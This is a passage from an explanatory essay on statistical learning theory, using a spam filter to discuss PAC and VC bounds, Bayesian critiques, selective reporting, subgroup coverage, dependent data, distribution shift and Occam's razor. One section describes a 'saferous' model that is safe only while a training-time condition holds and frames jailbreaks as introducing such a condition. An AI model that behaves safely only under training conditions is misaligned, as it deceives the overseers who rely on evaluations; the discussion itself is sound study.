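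Later distribution-free bounds addressed much of this criticism. Rademacher complexity accounts for repeated examples, the Occam bound allows unequal weights, and PAC-Bayes bounds cover a filter drawn at random from a chosen distribution. None of them needs a correct prior. However, their confidence level still refers to the draw of the sample, so the testing firm's problem would arise with any of them. Buntine also granted that Valiant's model produces valuable upper bounds.

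### What Wolpert's argument claims

David Wolpert, whose no-free-lunch theorems concern averages over all targets, made the point about conditioning more exactly. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, compares two quantities:

- E(C | d), the expected cost given the training data d that the learner has in hand;
- E(C | f, m), the expected cost given the target f and the sample size m, averaged over the samples that f could produce.

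Suppose C is the error on new inputs, d is the training data and f is the true labelling. Bayesians study the probability of C given d, while classical statistics and computational learning theory study the probability of C given f. Someone who has the data knows d but not f, so they want the probability of C given d. Deriving it from the probability of C given f requires a prior over possible labellings, P(f).

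Wolpert objects only to proving a result about one of the two quantities and then reading it as a result about the other, not to what learning theory conditions on. The quantities are answers to different questions, and both can be written in the single formalism he uses, the *extended Bayesian framework*. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) applies this objection to the VC bounds. It argues that we cannot conclude from a low empirical risk, a small VC dimension and a large sample that the off-training-set risk is small with high probability.

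The denied sentence differs from the VC theorem in that it concerns only the risk on unseen emails, which is almost the same as the true risk when few emails repeat. More importantly, it takes the low empirical risk as given. Under the theorem, a large gap between empirical and true risk is improbable, whatever D is. But the theorem gives no probability for a large gap among samples with low empirical risk, and the testing firm's table shows how different the two probabilities can be.

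Wolpert is right about the logic, but a large sample limits how wrong the misreading can be. A guesser practically never makes as few as 200 errors in 10,000 emails, so the makers would need an absurdly strong prior to keep believing that their filter guesses. Under a plausible prior, the true risk may still probably exceed the 2.25% limit, but only by a small margin, for example if nearly all filters on the market have a true risk of 2.5%. The makers can always say that either the true risk is at most 2.25% or they have drawn one of a set of samples that together occur at most 5% of the time.

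### A failure rate that holds under every prior

The main reply to the Bayesian criticism is that the guarantee requires no prior. Whatever the true risk, the limit fails with probability at most δ, so the average failure probability under any prior over true risks is also at most δ. Whether the testing firm received only guessers, only good filters or any mixture, at most 5% of its limits would be false in the long run.

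A Bayesian limit has no such protection. Suppose 999 in 1,000 filters are guessers, but the firm believes that 999 in 1,000 are good. By its calculation, a filter with four errors in ten has a 98% chance of being good, so the firm reports a limit of 10% for every filter with four errors or fewer. But 38% of guessers make four errors or fewer, so about 38% of all the firm's limits are false, although it calculated each of them to be at least 95% reliable.

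If the firm knows the true mixture, Bayesian limits are better than the test-set bound, both when they are higher and when they are lower. After one error in ten emails, the filter is probably a guesser, so the firm reports a limit of 50%. After 17 emails without an error, the probability that it is a guesser has dropped to 4.4%, so the firm can report a limit of 10%, compared with 16% from the test-set bound.

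Under any prior, the probability that the limit is false given the sample, averaged over all samples, equals the overall failure rate, which is at most δ. By Markov's inequality, the chance of drawing a sample for which this probability is t or more is at most δ/t. With δ = 0.05 and t = 1/2, someone with any prior has at most a 10% chance of drawing a sample after which they should think the limit more likely false than true. In the testing firm's case, the chance is 1.1%.

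Making δ very small comes close to the Bayesian reading without requiring a choice of prior. If the spam filter's makers lower δ to 0.0001 for their 200 errors in 10,000 emails, the limit rises only from 2.25% to about 2.6%. Whatever the prior, there is then at most a 1% chance of drawing a sample that gives the limit a posterior probability of 1% or more of being false. The limit rises more for small samples: with ten emails and no errors, the same change raises it from 26% to 60%.

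### What a known prior adds

Haussler (2017), in *Overview of the Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) Learning Framework*, explains why worst-case bounds predict experiments badly. A *learning curve* shows how a method's error falls as the sample grows, for one target and one input distribution. If we fix δ and plot the PAC guarantee against the sample size, we get the upper edge of the learning curves for all possible targets and distributions. Each experiment uses only one target and one distribution, so its curve lies below that edge and cannot show the edge itself.

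Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning*, trace the pessimism of the VC bounds to three assumptions: the hardest target in the class, the hardest input distribution, and the worst hypothesis that fits the sample. They replace the hardest target with one drawn from a prior P over H, and the worst hypothesis with the output of a particular method. Their model has no label noise. The learner sees the emails one at a time and guesses each label before being told the right one.

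After some emails, only part of H still agrees with every label. Let q be the share of the surviving prior weight that belongs to filters calling the next email spam. The *Bayes algorithm* follows the majority and errs with probability min(q, 1 − q), which is the best possible. The *Gibbs algorithm* draws one surviving filter at random, in proportion to its prior weight, and errs with probability 2q(1 − q), at most twice the best. The next label carries, on average,

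h(q) = −q·log₂(q) − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q)

bits of information about the target, and both error probabilities are at most h(q)/2. An email that the learner is likely to get wrong is therefore also one with an informative label.

The information the learner gains about the target adds up from email to email, and the total can't exceed the *entropy* of the prior, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed on average to identify the target. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most half the entropy, however many emails arrive. An even prior over a million filters has an entropy of 19.9 bits, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes on average. If the prior gives 99% of its weight to one filter and spreads 1% evenly over a million others, the entropy is 0.28 bits, and the learner makes at most 0.14 mistakes on average.

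For i.i.d. emails, Haussler and colleagues prove that the expected information gained from each label never increases from one email to the next. With the even prior, the chance of a mistake on the 1,000th email is therefore at most 1%. For the same million filters, the worst-case formula gives 1.7%, a bound that holds at 95% confidence for any filter that fits. An even prior over H adds little because it carries no information beyond the choice of H. A larger gain comes from knowing that some targets are much more common than others.

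If the assumed prior P is not the true one, Q, Haussler and colleagues add a penalty for the distance between them. The Gibbs algorithm shows where it comes from. When the target is f, the algorithm errs with probability 1 − r, where r is the share of the surviving weight that the next label leaves in place, and 1 − r is at most ln(1/r). Multiplied together, the shares give the weight that survives in the end, which is at least P(f) because f always survives. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

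ln(1/P(f)).

Averaged over targets drawn from Q, the bound is the entropy of Q (in natural logarithms) plus a penalty of KL(Q‖P). For the even prior the bound is 13.8 mistakes, whichever of the million filters is the target. For the lopsided prior it is 18.4 if the target is one of the million filters given little weight, so a wrong guess about the favourite adds at most five mistakes to the bound. If P gives the target no weight, there is no guarantee.

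Haussler and colleagues also derive worst-case results from the average-case ones. The labels of m emails contain at most the information needed to identify one of the possible label patterns, and Sauer's lemma bounds the number of patterns in terms of the VC dimension d. For any known prior, the expected number of mistakes on the first m emails is therefore at most (d/2)·log₂(em/d). For the hundred-word filters, this is about 408 mistakes in 10,000 emails, or 4%.

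A Bayesian analysis is most useful when there is a good estimate of the prior. Haussler writes that the Bayesian approach still needs *sensitivity analysis*, checking how much the results change when the prior does. A testing firm that has followed up thousands of old filters may have good base rates, but the makers of a new kind of filter have none.

### Many certificates, and the ones that people publish

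Suppose 1,000 firms each test one filter on their own sample and publish a 95% upper limit on its error rate. The firms may receive completely different mail, because the guarantee holds for every distribution D. On average, at most 50 of the limits are false. If the samples are independent, more than 70 limits would be false in fewer than one in 200 such rounds. If the firms all use the same test emails, the average is still at most 50, but one unrepresentative batch can make many of the limits false at once.

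Nobody can tell which 50 are false. A customer who relies on a randomly chosen certificate faces at most a 5% risk that it is false, but one who picks the certificate with the lowest limit may face a much higher risk.

The same thing happens when the testing firm publishes only favourable results. Suppose it publishes only limits below 50%, which make a filter appear better than chance. With ten emails per filter, it publishes 11,468 limits, of which 10,732 (94%) are false. The firm calculated every limit correctly, but the 5% guarantee covered all million tests, and the 988,532 limits it left out were all true.

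Choosing which limits to publish does not weaken the guarantee if the choice depends only on facts fixed before the test emails were drawn. For example, the firm may publish only the limits for filters written in Java, or only those from customers who paid. The guarantee breaks when the choice depends on the score. This can happen without anyone intending it. If vendors advertise good results but not bad ones, readers of the advertisements see a selected set of limits even though each vendor ran only one test.

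The firm can correct for selection by dividing δ by the number of filters tested. With a million filters and ten emails, the upper limit on the error rate is then 81% even for a filter that makes no errors, which is too high to be worth publishing. With 100 emails, a filter that makes ten errors gets a limit of 33%, and the probability that any of the million limits is false is at most 5%. A reader can make the same correction only if the firm discloses how many filters it tested.

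## Which new data the guarantee covers

In the theorem, "new data" means further independent draws from D, the distribution that produced the sample, and L_D(h) is the average error rate of h on those draws. New emails may differ from every email in the sample, but they must come from D. The filter's 2.25% limit therefore applies to mail with the same mixture of senders, topics and recipients as the test mail.

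*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a description of this mixture is part of any claim about an AI system in use. In its example, test drives of an automated vehicle on certain roads, in certain weather and traffic, support conclusions about those conditions, and extending the conclusions to other conditions requires more evidence.

### What an average hides

Suppose one email in 10,000 comes from the tax office. A sample of 10,000 emails contains none of these with probability 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The filter could block every tax office email, and this would add only 0.01 percentage points to its true risk.

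If a group of emails makes up a share g of all mail, the error rate within the group is at most L_D(h)/g. With a true risk of 2.25%, a group that makes up a tenth of the mail can have an error rate of up to 22.5%, and the filter could misclassify every email in a group that makes up 2%.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the problem with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The range should be right 95% of the time. *Split conformal prediction* can compute such ranges for any distribution. Researchers train a predictor on part of the data and record how far its predictions miss for, say, 99 other patients. The range for a new patient is the prediction plus or minus the 95th smallest of these misses. The new patient's miss is equally likely to rank anywhere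 among the 100, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than that. But this is an average over patients, so the ranges could be wrong for everyone under 25 if they were right often enough for everyone else.

### Why no guarantee can hold for each input

Patients would prefer a range that has a 95% chance of being right for people exactly like them. A method that guarantees this for every distribution must give ranges of infinite average length for almost every kind of patient, except kinds that have a positive probability of turning up again. Barber and colleagues restate this theorem, due to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. It holds because the outcome could jump at one exact combination of age, symptoms and family history, and no finite sample can exclude this.

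A similar argument applies to the spam filter. Imagine a procedure that takes m labelled emails and computes, for any given email x, an upper limit on the probability that the filter misclassifies x. For every D and every x, the limit must be correct with probability at least 1 − δ. Now take an email that makes up a share u of all mail, and let an opponent change D so that the filter always gets this one email wrong. Under the changed D, the limit for x must be 100% with probability at least 1 − δ. But the two distributions give the same samples unless x turns up, which happens with probability at most m·u. Under the original D, the limit is therefore also 100% with probability at least

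1 − δ − m·u.

For 10,000 emails, δ = 0.05 and an email x that makes up one in a billion emails, this is about 95%, even if the filter always classifies x correctly.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, that the ranges should be right 95% of the time in every group that contains at least 10% of patients. One crude way to meet it is to compute ranges that are right for 99.5% of all patients. Even if the remaining 0.5% all belong to one group of 10%, they make up only 5% of that group. They proved that no distribution-free method does essentially better on average length when no single kind of patient has positive probability. The weaker requirement is still too strong because it covers every possible group of that size, including groups that contain all the patients whose ranges are wrong.

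### Groups fixed in advance

The makers can get useful guarantees for groups they list before the test. For example, the test emails from one department are independent draws from D restricted to that department, so the test-set bound applies to them. With 20 departments, 500 emails from each and δ = 0.05 split evenly among the departments, a department with 10 errors has an upper limit of about 4.5% on its error rate, compared with 2.25% for all 10,000 emails together. A department with ten emails has a limit of 45%, even if the filter makes no errors on them.

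Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how many examples such certificates require. They consider systems that answer only when confident enough, and aim to certify an error rate of at most 10% with a total failure probability of 5%. If the true error rate is 5%, a single group needs 179 examples for an 80% chance of getting its certificate, and fifty groups need 450 each. The number of groups matters far less than the margin between the true error rate and the target, because δ enters the calculation through a logarithm. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407 examples.

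The groups may overlap, and there may be infinitely many of them. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a collection of groups by its VC dimension, just as one does for a class of filters. When the VC dimension is small compared with the number of examples in the smallest group, their method gives ranges close to those that someone who knew D would compute around the same predictions. But if the collection can pick out every subset of almost any 2n + 2 patients, where n is the sample size, nothing essentially better than the crude method exists. (This second result requires the method to work for a slightly wider set of data sources than i.i.d. ones.)

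The 95% in these results is an average over samples as well as patients. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) uses a randomised method to achieve exactly that average in every group on a finite list. For a particular sample, the share of correct ranges in a group can be lower. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a bound in which the possible shortfall is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) reduces the shortfall to the order of one over the square root of the average number of examples per group, which is the best possible rate.

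### Examples that depend on one another

Spam arrives in campaigns, so test emails are often not independent. Suppose the 10,000 test emails consist of 100 campaigns with 100 identical copies each. The filter treats all copies alike, so its 200 errors come from two campaigns. That amounts to two errors in 100 independent draws, which raises the upper limit on the error rate from 2.25% to 6.2%.

Similar emails within a campaign reduce the precision of the measured error rate less than identical ones do. Let b be the number of emails per campaign and ρ the correlation between the filter's errors on two emails from the same campaign. The variance of the measured error rate is then 1 + (b − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent emails, so the *effective sample size* of m emails is m/(1 + (b − 1)ρ). With 100 emails per campaign and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 emails give about the same precision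 as 920 independent ones.

When the draws are not independent, the worst case is a sample made up of copies of a single random email. Aaronson gives this example in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 15* and adds that independence within every group of k examples is not enough for PAC learning, whatever fixed number k is.

The sample of identical copies is still *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the emails is equally likely. I.i.d. draws are exchangeable too, and the shuffling step of the VC proof uses no other property of them. Conformal prediction also needs only exchangeability, as Barber and colleagues point out. Exchangeability supports conclusions about the next emails in the same sequence. If the filter classifies all 10,000 copies correctly, it will also classify the next copy correctly, but its success on the copies gives almost no information about its risk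 under D.

For a filter fixed in advance, the shuffling step also limits the error rate on the next m emails, S′:

P[ L_S′(h) − L_S(h) ≥ t ] ≤ e^(−mt²/2).

With 200 errors in the first 10,000 emails and δ = 0.05, the error rate on the next 10,000 is at most 4.4%.

The makers can create exchangeability by shuffling. If they shuffle an archive of 20,000 emails and test the filter on half of them, the bound holds for the other half, however strongly the emails depend on one another. It doesn't cover emails outside the archive. When every campaign has copies in both halves, a good score on one half guarantees a good score on the other but is weak evidence of how the filter will do on next month's campaigns.

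Dependence between emails weakens the guarantee less if it fades with distance. Suppose each email in a stream is, with probability one half, a copy of the one before it, and otherwise a fresh draw from D. This is a *Markov chain*, a process whose next step depends on the past only through the present. If the makers keep only every 20th email, two neighbours in the reduced sample are dependent only if there was no fresh draw in 20 steps, which has a probability of about one in a million. This leaves 500 of the 10,000 emails, and the chance that at least one neighbouring pair is dependent is below 0.05%. With 10 errors among the 500, the test-set bound gives a limit of 3.4%, which fails with probability at most 5.05%.

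The same trick works for other processes whose distribution does not change over time. If the makers keep k emails that are a places apart, the test-set bound fails with probability at most

δ + (k − 1)·β(a).

Here β(a) measures how much emails depend on those a or more places earlier. It is the *total variation distance* between the actual process and one in which the earlier and later emails are independent. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. A process is *mixing* if β(a) shrinks to zero as a grows. This bound is not fully distribution-free, because we have to supply β(a). Without further assumptions, we can't determine it from a finite sample, since the dependence might follow a cycle longer than the sample.

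Aaronson mentions a proof by David Aldous and Umesh Vazirani that a kind of PAC learning remains possible for samples from a Markov chain.

### When the mail in use comes from another source

Suppose that after the test a new spam campaign makes up 5% of all mail and the filter misclassifies all of it. The other 95% is as before. If the old risk is at the limit of 2.25%, the new risk is 0.95 × 2.25% + 5%, or about 7.1%. The certificate is still correct, but it covers the mix of mail the firm received before the campaign.

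Spammers can do much more damage than this if they react to the filter. If they find out which messages get through and send only those, the filter misses all their spam. This can happen even when the risk under D is low, because messages that were very rare under D can later make up all of the spam.

Let D′ be the distribution of mail in use. The errors of any filter form an event, a set of email-label pairs, and so the probability of that event under D′ exceeds its probability under D by at most the total variation distance:

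L_D′(h) ≤ L_D(h) + TV(D, D′).

In the example, the distance is at most 5 points, so the bound is 7.25%. The bound is useful only if someone knows how far apart D and D′ are.

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) study what the makers can find out about D′ when they have plenty of labelled mail from D, the *source*, but only unlabelled mail from D′, the *target*. In one of their examples, a firm has trained a spam filter on its current users' mail and wants to adapt it to a new user. The paper's first bound is that the target risk is at most the source risk, plus a distance d₁ between the two distributions of emails (twice the total variation distance), plus the average difference between the two labelling rules.

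No finite sample gives an accurate estimate of d₁ for arbitrary distributions. If all the emails in both samples are different, we can't tell from the samples whether they came from one enormous pool or from two pools with no email in common. d₁ is also stricter than necessary, because it counts every possible event, while the filters in H can make errors only on certain sets of emails.

Their second bound therefore uses a distance that depends on H:

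L_D′(h) ≤ L_D(h) + ½·d_HΔH(D, D′) + λ.

Any two filters in H disagree on some share of the source mail and some share of the target mail. The term ½·d_HΔH is the largest difference between these two shares for any pair of filters. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source risk and target risk that any single filter in H achieves. Let h* be that filter. The proof has three steps:

- L_D′(h) is at most L_D′(h*) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target mail, because h can err only where h* errs or the two disagree.
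- That rate is at most ½·d_HΔH higher than the rate at which they disagree on source mail.
- They disagree on source mail at a rate of at most L_D(h) + L_D(h*), because one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree.

The makers can estimate ½·d_HΔH without labels. They mix source and target emails and look for the classifier that best tells them apart, where each candidate classifier sorts emails by whether a particular pair of filters in H disagrees on them. If even the best classifier does no better than guessing, the distance is small. Finding the best one is usually intractable, and a search that misses it underestimates the distance. The allowance for sampling error is also large. For the hundred-word filters, it is 179 percentage points with 10,000 unlabelled emails from each distribution, and 22 points with a million from each.

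Estimating λ requires labels from the target. Suppose newsletters make up 10% of mail at both firms, but the old firm's staff want them and the new firm's staff regard them as spam. The emails have the same distribution at both firms, so every distance between the two distributions is zero. Yet any filter is wrong about each newsletter at one of the two firms, so λ is at least 10%. A filter that is perfect at the old firm has an error rate of at least 10% at the new one. The old firm's labels and the new firm's unlabelled mail would not reveal this.

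| Quantity | What the makers need to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Source risk L_D(h) | Labelled source mail |
| Total variation distance, d₁ | Impossible from finite samples for arbitrary distributions |
| ½·d_HΔH | Unlabelled mail from both sources |
| λ, difference in labelling | Labelled mail from both sources |

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds the same kinds of terms throughout the field, and notes that estimating the last one usually requires at least some labelled target data. But if the filter's makers have labelled target mail, they can also apply the test-set bound to it directly. If the filter makes 10 errors on 500 random emails from the new firm, the upper limit on its error rate there is 3.4%, regardless of how it performed at the old firm.

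### How much performance drops in practice

The rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, described earlier, provide a well-known measurement of natural shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) report that the best ImageNet model had an error rate of 17.1% on the original test pictures (95% interval 16.8% to 17.5%) and 27.8% on the new ones.

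Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts: the effect of reusing the old test set, the difference between the two distributions, and sampling error. With 10,000 new pictures, sampling error is at most about one point either way. Reuse is an unlikely cause, because later models, tuned for longer on the same test set, lost less accuracy than earlier ones. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set came with 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The remaining explanation is the difference between the distributions. The researchers could reproduce the old ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by choosing only the easiest of their candidate pictures, so a small change in how people select pictures can move the error rate by far more than the width of the interval.

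More recently, Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They trained small language models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on prompts from one period, user group or place, and tested them on prompts from another. A separate model judged whether each model's answers were better than those of a model trained on prompts that matched the test prompts. Models trained on prompts from earlier periods lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on prompts from a different user group or place lost about 88% and won 1–2%.

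These results are relative, so they don't show how often the answers were bad. A larger measured shift also didn't mean a larger loss. Prompts from different user groups were more similar than prompts from different periods (0.61 against 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the losses between user groups were twice as large. The competing models in the comparisons over time had also trained on earlier prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

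Priye and colleagues tested certificates under controlled shifts, using a system that sorts users' requests by intent and aims for 90% of the answers it gives to be correct. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of the total, only 75.3% of its answers were correct. Reweighting the calibration examples to match the new mixture raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. A change in which answers are correct was worse, because reweighting can't correct for it if the distribution of requests stays the same. With a 5% shift of this kind, fresh labels restored the precision, but the system lost roughly half its answers. With a 10% shift, the recalibrated system answered nothing.

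### Conditions that end after training

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before some future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

Ebtekar and colleagues describe a version for AI safety. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training but not in use. They call a response "saferous" if it is safe and E holds, or if it is dangerous and E does not hold. Every safe response in the training data is therefore also saferous, so the data fit both descriptions equally well. Ebtekar and colleagues add that most *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a language model to give responses its developers tried to prevent, can be seen as introducing such a condition.

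If E always holds under D, a safe system and a saferous one have the same true risk, so a generalisation bound that is correct for one is correct for the other and does not need to distinguish them. If E was chosen in advance and holds for all 10,000 examples in a sample, the zero-error form of the test-set bound shows, with 95% confidence, that E fails in at most 0.03% of draws from D. The bound gives no information about how often E fails in use.

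In the discussion of Aaronson's lecture, Wei Dai asks whether PAC learning just assumes the grue problem away by requiring i.i.d. samples. Aaronson replies that a learner must always restrict the class of hypotheses, for example by complexity, and that this excludes grue-like concepts that are complicated enough. But "safe until 2030" adds only a date to "safe", so most classes that include hypotheses with dates will contain both.

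Dai's point about i.i.d. samples explains more. If each email includes its date, this year's sample and next year's mail can't come from the same D, because no email in the sample has next year's date. The theorem then doesn't apply to next year's mail. If the makers leave out the date, no filter can depend on it, but any change in the correct labels next year is a change in D. In both cases the i.i.d. assumption excludes the possibility that makes grue a problem.

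More varied data can remove a particular condition. Ebtekar and colleagues mention image classifiers that recognise water birds by the water in the background. They suggest asking whether an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power would make the same mistake after seeing the same pictures. If so, better training methods won't help, and developers need to supply the missing information, such as pictures of water birds on land.

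### How far data can test the assumption

Some violations of the i.i.d. assumption can be detected from the sample. If the emails are exchangeable, the filter's 200 errors should be spread at random over the order of arrival. Suppose 80 of them fall in the first half and 120 in the second. Only about one in 190 random shuffles of the emails gives a split at least this uneven, so the split is good evidence that something changed. The test requires no knowledge of D, because shuffling the emails is enough to find how often such a split would occur by chance.

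Testing the order of the examples cannot detect a violation of the i.i.d. assumption that leaves all orders equally likely. For example, if a coin toss decided at the start whether all the mail would come from one source or another, the emails are exchangeable but not independent. The sample is exactly like an i.i.d. sample from the chosen source, so no analysis of it can detect the coin toss. Nor can any analysis of the sample detect a change that begins after the last example.

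To detect such a change, the makers have to compare the sample with mail received in use. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tried this for networks that classify images of the ground taken from above. The networks were accurate on held-out images from the original collection but less accurate on other collections. The shift was easier to detect in larger batches of new images, but the same detector could work well for one network or shift and badly for another.

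Detectors that work without labels cannot find a change that affects only the labels, such as the different views about newsletters. Checking labels takes people's time, and a small check can miss small changes. A random sample of 300 emails has about a 5% chance of containing none from a campaign that makes up 1% of mail, and about a 74% chance if the campaign makes up 0.1%. In experiments by Priye and colleagues, monitoring caught a 2.5% shift in the correct answers within 2,000 probes in 11.3% of cases.

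The makers can also ensure that the i.i.d. assumption holds. If they store all the mail a firm receives in a month, pick emails from it at random with replacement and have people label them, the draws are independent and come from one distribution, however the mail came about. The test-set bound then applies to the filter's error rate on that month's mail at that firm.

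## Whether the guarantees justify inductive learning

When the makers of the spam filter test it on a random sample of this month's mail, the bound covers the whole month's mail, and they don't have to assume that the unlabelled emails resemble the labelled ones. They can't sample next month's mail yet, so they have to assume that it will be like this month's.

David Hume asked in 1748 what could justify such an assumption. Past observations do not logically imply anything about future ones. The sun has risen every day so far, but it could fail to rise tomorrow without contradiction. Arguing that nature will probably stay regular because it always has been is circular, since that argument already infers the future from the past.

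A theorem that holds for every D is deductive, so its conclusion can't go beyond its premises. One premise is that all examples, past and future, come independently from the same D. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, notes that this already works as a kind of assumption that nature is uniform. The theorem bears on Hume's problem by showing that very little else is needed. Anyone who grants the i.i.d. assumption can bound the error rate of a spam filter fixed in advance, without knowing which emails are common or what makes them spam. To learn a good filter, however, the makers also need a class H that contains one, and most of the philosophical dispute concerns how they could justify their choice of H.

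### Reliable methods

One response to Hume is to ask which methods of inference are reliable, instead of asking for a proof that nature is regular. The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni took this approach in *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), drawing on statistical learning theory. ERM is a good example of a reliable method, since it learns any class of finite VC dimension, whatever D is.

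For richer classes, according to Sterkenburg, the book mentions only *universal consistency*, which means that for every D, a method's true risk approaches the lowest possible risk as the sample grows without limit. Some very poor learners have this property, such as a filter that gives each email the label it has carried most often so far and lets through every email it has not seen before. Emails are finite strings of characters, so they can all be listed, and for any D some finite part of the list accounts for 99.9% of mail. Once the sample contains each of those emails many times, the filter is nearly as good as any filter can be. But it never generalises from one email to another, and the sample size it needs depends on the unknown D. In a 2008 review, Kevin Kelly and Conor Mayo-Wilson criticised the book on this point and drew attention to the stronger guarantees that hold at a given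 sample size.

### Justification relative to a class

ERM's guarantee compares the chosen filter only with other members of H, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this is the right kind of justification to ask for. They distinguish two ways of thinking about a learning method. If we treat it as a function from data to a hypothesis, the no-free-lunch theorems show that every method has its own bias, which needs a justification. We can also treat it as a function of both the data and a class H that the user supplies. ERM is of this second kind, since nobody can run it without naming a class. The bias then lies in the user's choice of H, and a good method does as well as possible with whatever class the user chooses.

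By this standard ERM is better than anti-ERM. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the same case for *cross-validation*, which Wolpert had argued is no more justified than *anti-cross-validation*. Cross-validation splits the data into parts, repeatedly trains on all but one part and tests on the part left out, and keeps the candidate with the best average score. Anti-cross-validation keeps the candidate with the worst score.

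Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace the sceptical reading of these theorems to Hume. In their view, both Hume's argument and much of the debate about no free lunch presuppose that inductive methods must rest on a general postulate that the world is suited to induction. Some philosophers deny that any sensible postulate of this kind exists and hold that each inductive inference rests on assumptions about its own subject. An inference about spam needs assumptions about spam but none about nature as a whole. The makers of a spam filter express those assumptions by choosing H.

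This justifies ERM only conditionally. If H contains a good filter and the mail is i.i.d., ERM will probably find a good filter. Hume's question still applies to both conditions. The makers can partly check the first condition, because if every filter in a small class errs often on the sample, the class is probably poor. Sterkenburg notes that the makers can then try another class, though they need fresh emails or a bound that covers both classes. But the theory gives no guidance on which class to try next, because a class and its scrambled version get the same guarantee.

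### Can experience choose the class?

A learner that starts without any bias never acquires one from experience, because the counting argument of Ebtekar and colleagues applies to whole problems too. So the makers can't justify their choice of class just by pointing out that filters that score words did well on last year's spam.

They direct this against Micah Goldblum and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that one kind of model can work in many fields because real data sets have low complexity and machine-learning models favour functions of low complexity. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute the observation, but they object that it rests on past success and so cannot be the ultimate reason to expect success on the next data set. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, report a related finding, that deep neural networks learn simple functions of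 yes-or-no inputs well but do badly on the vast majority, which are complex. They therefore see the key question as why the data that people care about are so simple.

Evolution produced creatures that learn, and Ebtekar and colleagues suggest how evolution could have had a bias from the start. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that simple circuits can compute would have been more common in the earliest populations. Creatures that survived a few tests would then do better than chance on the next one. This may explain why good learners exist, but it doesn't give a learner the grounds Hume asked for to trust its bias on a new problem.

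### The theorem named after Occam's razor

Another idea is to let simplicity choose the class. Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. In 1987 Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth published a theorem that many computer scientists have taken as a justification of it. The theorem belongs to the realisable case. Let ℓ be the length in bits of the description of the target f. An *Occam algorithm* for H takes m examples and

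- returns a hypothesis that fits all of them and has a description of at most ℓ^c·m^α bits, where c is at least 1 and α is at least 0 but less than 1;
- runs in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the sample.

By the theorem, any class with an Occam algorithm is efficiently PAC learnable. Blumer and colleagues didn't require the shortest description that fits, because finding it is NP-hard for some classes, so no fast method exists unless P = NP.

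The proof counts descriptions. Fewer than 2^(L+1) descriptions have at most L bits. Dividing δ equally among them in the zero-error form of the test-set bound limits the true risk of the returned hypothesis, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

((L + 1)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

Suppose ℓ = 100, c = 1 and α = 1/2, so that L = 100·√m. With δ = 0.05, the limit is 69% for 10,000 emails, 6.9% for a million and 0.69% for a hundred million. Because α is less than 1, the permitted length grows more slowly than the sample, so the limit falls towards zero.

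### Few hypotheses or simple ones

Suppose, for example, that every string of up to 29 bits describes a different filter, giving about a billion filters. Before seeing any data, the makers pick 1,000 of them, then test these on 200 emails. A filter with a true risk of 5% or more classifies all 200 correctly with probability at most 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500. By the union bound, the chance that at least one such filter among the thousand does so is at most 3.5%.

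This calculation uses the number of filters but not their descriptions, so the result is the same whether the makers picked the thousand filters with the shortest descriptions, the thousand with the longest, or a thousand at random. The choice does affect whether the correct filter is among the thousand. If each of the billion filters is equally likely to be correct, any thousand they pick has about a one in a million chance of including the correct one. The shortest thousand are a better choice only if correct filters tend to have short descriptions, which the proof does not assume.

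Cosma Shalizi's online note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* makes the same point with a set picked out by prime numbers. The argument would work as well for a random set of the same density, because it depends only on the set having few members.

### The Anti-Occam algorithm

An Occam algorithm searches only the C hypotheses with the shortest descriptions, where C is about 2 to the power ℓ^c·m^α. Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) defines an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that searches the C most complex hypotheses, and proves that it needs no more examples than the Occam algorithm. If the Occam guarantee is a reason to favour simple hypotheses, then the Anti-Occam guarantee is also a reason to favour complex ones.

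The Anti-Occam algorithm works only if at least one of the C most complex hypotheses fits the sample. Herrmann argues that Occam algorithms have the same problem. Because the target is unknown, nobody can be sure that it is among the short hypotheses, so Occam algorithms must rely on a tacit assumption that H contains many hypotheses similar enough to the target to fit the sample.

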